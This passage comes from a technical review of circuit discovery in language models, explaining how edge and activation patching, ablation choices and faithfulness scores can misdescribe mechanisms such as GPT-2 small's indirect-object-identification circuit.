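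The ablation value similarly affected how much the circuits varied between runs. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran ACDC with the heads of each layer in different orders. With resample ablation, the average circuit had 353 connections, of which 174 (about half) appeared in every run. With zero ablation, the average circuit had 2,195 connections, of which 302 (14%) appeared in every run.

The number of circuits that pass also depends on the required accuracy. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched for small sufficient circuits in a simulated nervous system whose wiring follows a map of real neural connections. The search found only one circuit of the smallest size with a tolerance of 0.05, but at least three of nearly the same size with a tolerance of 0.10.

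Weak tests therefore explain much of the variation, especially the very low overlaps under zero ablation, but not all of it. Even with resample ablation and the full next-token distribution, some pairs of IOI circuits shared only about a third of their combined connections. Choosing the smallest circuit won't always resolve the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues question whether a researcher should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more component.

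They also point out that a unique explanation isn't always necessary. If a researcher only wants to predict or control a behaviour, several circuits may serve equally well. But someone who claims that a model uses particular connections needs evidence that favours them over the alternatives. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. Doing so raised their circuits' accuracy by about 5 points. This method removes connections that depend on one sample of prompts, but it can't rule out a bias built into the search, such as one caused by ACDC's fixed order of visits, because that bias would recur in every run.

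## What can a test of connections still miss?

A list of connections can pass an edge-level test and still misdescribe how the model works, even if no other list would score as well. The list omits which routes run through each connection, at which tokens the connection matters and what signal it carries. The test also puts the model into states that no prompt produces, and researchers usually summarise its results in one average.

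### Many routes share one connection

Suppose heads A and B both send their outputs to an MLP block, which sends its output to heads C and D. In one explanation, A's information goes to C and B's goes to D. In another, the destinations are swapped. Both explanations include the same four connections, so they get the same edge-level score.

If we count routes as before, a connection in GPT-2 small from one layer's MLP block to a head in the next layer lies on 26¹¹ routes, or about 4 × 10¹⁵.

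Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, introduced IPE (Isolating Path Effects), which looks for important routes from the token input to the logits. It changes the values passed along one route, either to remove the route's effect or to replace it with the effect a corrupted prompt would have produced. Treeified path patching can already isolate one route, although they argue that existing edge and path patching methods change a set of routes that share connections. Their argument does hold for edge patches. IPE adds a way to search for the routes that matter.

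On the IOI task, IPE recovered the published circuit. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, compared IPE with other methods. They scored each method by how far its circuits were from 100% faithfulness, averaged over circuits containing between 0.1% and 50% of the model, so a score of 0 is perfect.

| Method | IOI in GPT-2 small | IOI in Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) |
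|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IPE | 0.02 | 0.57 |

IPE tied for the best score on GPT-2 small but did little better than random choice on Qwen-2.5. Entrants had to submit lists of components and connections, so the scores show only whether the routes that IPE found led to a good list, without testing the routes themselves.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) describes an algorithm that finds the strongest routes through a network without listing them all. In a model of the mouse retina, one route between cell types was enough to approximate which part of an image a cell responds to. In an image transformer, heads in different layers excited or inhibited one another, and some of these relationships changed sign from one image to the next, so an average over many inputs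 could hide them.

In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues describe a language model's skill as a single chain of components. A single chain would be too simple to describe the IOI circuit, which detects the repeated name in two ways.

### Connections merged over token positions

Most automated methods give each connection one score for the whole prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this can cause. A connection that scores +100 at one token and −100 at another gets a total of 0, so the search drops it. A connection that scores 2 at one token and 0 elsewhere ranks below one that scores 1.5 at each of two tokens, even though the first has the larger effect at a single token.

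They measured both problems on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Letting scores of opposite sign cancel between tokens changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while rankings made with the same method on different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9%. Ranking connections by their largest score at any token, instead of adding up the sizes of their scores, changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% between samples. How tokens are merged therefore affects which connections a search selects, but these figures don't measure which selection is better.

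Their alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each connection separately at each token. It also scores connections inside a head that run from one token to another. For example, it replaces the value at one earlier token, recalculates the head's output at the current token, and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient there.

On the Greater-Than task, PEAP's circuits were about as faithful as position-blind ones but had orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a position-blind circuit has to include each chosen connection at every token.

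Merging tokens also weakens the test of a finished circuit. If an explanation includes the right connection but at the wrong token, a test that ignores position still keeps the connection clean at the right token, so the test can miss the error. This may be why the Docstring circuit's score changed so much when Miller and colleagues kept the circuit only at its stated positions.

Scoring by position is harder when prompts differ in length. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. Circuits were about as faithful when a language model labelled the spans as when people did. But the method adds up the scores within each span, so opposite effects inside a long span can still cancel.

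### The right connection with the wrong signal

An edge patch can show that S-Inhibition Head 8.6 affects the query of Name Mover 9.9, but not whether the signal means "avoid John", "avoid the first name" or something else.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, divide each connection into separate signals. A standard way of factorising a matrix, the singular value decomposition, turns the weights that match a head's queries and keys into a list of paired directions. In GPT-2 small, each head has 64 pairs. Apart from constants,

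attention score = sum over pairs of (query-side input along u) × σ × (key-side input along v)

where u and v are the two directions in a pair and σ is the pair's strength. A sender can affect where the head attends only through what it writes along these directions.

The ACC++ method starts with a head that attends strongly to some token. It ranks every combination of sender and direction by its estimated effect on that attention weight, then removes combinations in order until the calculated weight falls below a threshold. The removed combinations are the signals. Repeating this for earlier heads gives a circuit for a single prompt, without a corrupted prompt or any patching.

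Franco and colleagues traced circuits for IOI prompts written from 15 sentence templates, with the names in either order. They compared the circuits at three levels of detail:

| What the circuits have in common | Number of possibilities in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Components | 156 |
| Connections into attention heads | 10,296 |
| Connections and the direction of the signal | 658,944 |

Circuits for similar prompts generally grouped together more clearly at each finer level. At the finest level, GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two groups by which name came first.

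Name Mover head 9.9 appears in typical circuits from both groups, but the signals reaching its query differ so much that their cosine similarity is negative. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads seem to mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". This method can't work when the right name comes first. In those prompts, the signals seem to mark more general structure, such as words that repeat or mirror earlier ones. Describing head 8.6 only as steering head 9.9 away from the repeated name would leave out this difference.

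The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the fact that the signals differ. A language model wrote each description after seeing texts where the signal was strong, and another model checked whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. The descriptions passed for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, but for only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also explains where heads attend but not what they copy, and it doesn't trace what causes an MLP block to write a signal.

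Patching can test a signal's content if the experimenter changes only part of the signal. Wang and colleagues did this when they separately reversed the name information and the position information from the S-Inhibition Heads.

### Interactions that single patches can't detect

Researchers often measure a component's effect once and assume it stays the same when other parts of the circuit change. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why patching one component at a time generally can't test this assumption.

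Suppose component A outputs a single number a, and component B computes b = ma + c from it. Patching A makes B recompute, so the pair (a, b) moves along the line b = ma + c. Patching B leaves A at its clean value a₀, so the pair moves along the line a = a₀. Patching a single component can therefore only produce points on these two lines.

Now take any formula for the model's output and add the term

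λ(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The factor (a − a₀) is zero when only B is patched, and (b − ma − c) is zero when only A is patched. The extra term therefore doesn't change the formula's predictions for these patches, however large λ is.

For example, suppose b = 2a, with clean values a = 1 and b = 2. The table compares three possible formulas for the output.

| Intervention | a | b | a + b | a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a) | a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2) |
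|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A to 0, B recomputes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Patch B to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set A to 0, hold B at 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Set A to 0 and B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Node patches can't distinguish a + b from the formula with (b − 2a), but an edge patch can, because patching only the connection from A to the output changes a while b stays at 2. Patching one connection at a time always leaves either a = 1 or b = 2, so it can't distinguish a + b from the formula with (b − 2), though node patches can. Even using both kinds of patch would miss a term that contains all three factors, (a − 1)(b − 2a)(b − 2).

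#### The four-point contrast

Kadu and colleagues propose measuring B's effect twice, once with A changed and once with A clean. Writing Y for the model's output,

contrast = [Y(A changed, B changed) − Y(A changed, B clean)] − [Y(A clean, B changed) − Y(A clean, B clean)]

The contrast is zero if B's effect stays the same. For a + b in the table, it is (1 − 2) − (2 − 3) = 0. For the formula with (b − 2a), it is (0 − 0) − (2 − 3) = 1, and for the formula with (b − 2), it is (2 − 2) − (2 − 3) = 1. The contrast therefore detects both interactions but doesn't distinguish between them.

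Patching one component at a time misses more as the number of components grows. If the connections are linear and the possible formulas are polynomials of degree at most three, it leaves 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of formulas untested with two components and 71.4% with five.

Trained models are less extreme because their connections aren't exactly linear. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found no formula of this type that single patches missed completely. But in 171 of them, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both components as when they patched only one.

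#### The S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads

They then measured the contrast for four S-Inhibition Heads and three Name Movers in GPT-2 small. For each pair of heads, they ran 256 combinations of replacement outputs. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition Head changed the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size (a root mean square over the 256 combinations). The largest change for any single combination in a run had a median of 17.4%.

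A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small contrasts in all eight sentence templates. However, Kadu and colleagues couldn't determine whether these were larger than the contrasts for heads with no known role in the task, because most of the latter were too close to the computation's numerical noise.

This experiment doesn't test whether one head affects the other, which is the link that the IOI explanation describes. The S-Inhibition Heads are supposed to change the Name Movers' queries, and so change what the Name Movers write. Kadu and colleagues fixed the Name Mover's output, which blocks this route. Their result shows only that the rest of the model combines the two heads' outputs almost by simple addition.

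Interactions can be much larger when the outputs of the remaining heads can change in response to an ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating just the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by about 1.1 when the circuit has already been ablated. A faithfulness test measures only the effect with the circuit intact.

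### Inputs that no prompt produces

Resample ablation uses values that the model actually computes, but an edge patch combines values from two prompts in the same receiver. Suppose a neuron outputs B − A when that is positive and 0 otherwise. A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one, so the neuron outputs 0 on each. Patching only the connection from A gives the neuron A = 0 and B = 1. It now outputs 1, so the patch has an effect through a neuron that is inactive on both prompts.

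Node patching and edge patching can both mix clean and corrupted values. Edge patching also sends a component's corrupted value to one receiver and its clean value to the others. No single prompt can produce this, because a component has only one output at each token.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of the language model Chinchilla, mentions unintended effects of mixing activations from two prompts as a possible complication. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested a wide variety of intervention methods and found that they often produce internal states outside the model's normal range. The paper distinguishes harmless departures from pernicious ones, which can mislead researchers about how the model normally works. It also proposes a training loss to reduce the problem, but this doesn't apply to ordinary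 edge patching, which involves no training.

A more practical remedy is to check the patched states. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, records the average and variation of each component's activations on ordinary inputs. It calculates the patched activation's Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the activation is from the average relative to that variation. The library flags the patch if this distance is above 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the outputs, and harmless otherwise.

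This check has two weaknesses. First, ordinary activations are also far from the average in a space with many dimensions. For a vector of 768 numbers, the size of GPT-2 small's residual stream, a typical distance is about 28, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost everything unless the software rescales it. Second, a large effect doesn't show that a patch is misleading, since patching an important component should have a large effect. For edge patches, the experimenter would also need to check the receiver's mixed input, because the sender's replacement value may look normal.

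Using similar clean and corrupted prompts should reduce the problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that, if the later computation is smooth, the interaction between a patched component and the rest of the model has an upper limit. The limit is the product of three quantities: how far the patch moves the component's output, how far changing the prompt moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves. For subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996.

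But similar prompts can also hide part of the mechanism. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swapped the two names, none of the four Induction Heads ranked in the top 26 under noising. One of them, head 5.5, ranked second when the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. A prompt with swapped names still repeats a name, so it differs little from the original in what the repetition-detecting heads respond to.

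Tests on compiled models may miss the problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 programs compiled with Tracr and found almost no interaction in 99 of them, so a patching method that works perfectly on these models could still fail on a trained one.

It is unclear how much unnatural mixtures distort a typical edge score. A large interaction between components doesn't prove distortion, because the parts of a real mechanism often depend on one another.

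### Errors that cancel and mistakes that disappear

Scoring a circuit means ablating everything outside it at once, so the resulting errors can cancel. Suppose eight connections contribute +5, +3, +2, +1, −1, −1, −2 and −3 to a logit difference of 4. A circuit with only the +5 and one −1 also gives 4, so it gets a perfect score. The six omitted connections add up to zero, although two of them each change the result by 3. A search for a small circuit with a score near 100% would favour this circuit over a larger one that includes the +3 and the −3.

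Ablating random subsets of the omitted connections would reveal the problem. If they didn't matter, the result would stay at 4 whichever ones the experimenter ablated. Here, leaving only the −3 in place gives 1, and leaving only the +3 in place gives 7.

Real circuits can also get a good average score without behaving like the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The table shows how often four circuits chose the same name as the model under mean ablation.

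| IOI circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, 26 heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that disagrees with the model's wrong answer gives the right one. These circuits therefore answer correctly on most of the prompts where the model fails. This barely affects the overall average because the model rarely fails. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of all prompts.

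A circuit specified as a set of connections, as three of the four circuits are, can have high average faithfulness and still fail to reproduce most of the model's errors. With resample ablation, the Edge Pruning circuits had an almost perfect average faithfulness of 100.2% but reproduced only 17.6% of the model's errors.

#### What the published circuit leaves out

Zhang and colleagues then looked for heads that would make the published IOI circuit reproduce the errors it had missed. They added 63 combinations of head and token position. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%.

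The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original. Many depended on the object in the sentence, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to". When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information from the object with information from "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects the choice of name partly through the S-Inhibition Heads, a connection that the published explanation doesn't mention.

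The Name Movers' keys also mattered. Replacing only their keys at the correct name with those from the larger circuit made the original circuit reproduce 35 of the 137 errors. Wang and colleagues had left the keys out of their search, which may be a good approximation for most prompts but misses part of why the model sometimes fails.

Near-ties are a simpler explanation for some of the gap between right and wrong answers. Models often make errors when two answers are nearly tied, and a small inaccuracy in the circuit can then change the result. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close to a tie, the gap shrank in several tests with multiple-choice science questions, but it remained for every IOI circuit in the table.

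The rarity of wrong answers doesn't fully explain why a circuit reproduces them less often than right ones. On the harder science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the prompts used to find the circuit wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Giving errors more weight during the search helps circuits reproduce them but lowers agreement on right answers. When errors counted for half of the total weight in ACDC, the IOI circuits reproduced 37.0% of the model's errors instead of 9.3%, while agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Not every circuit matches errors less often than right answers. On the Docstring task, an EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers under mean ablation.
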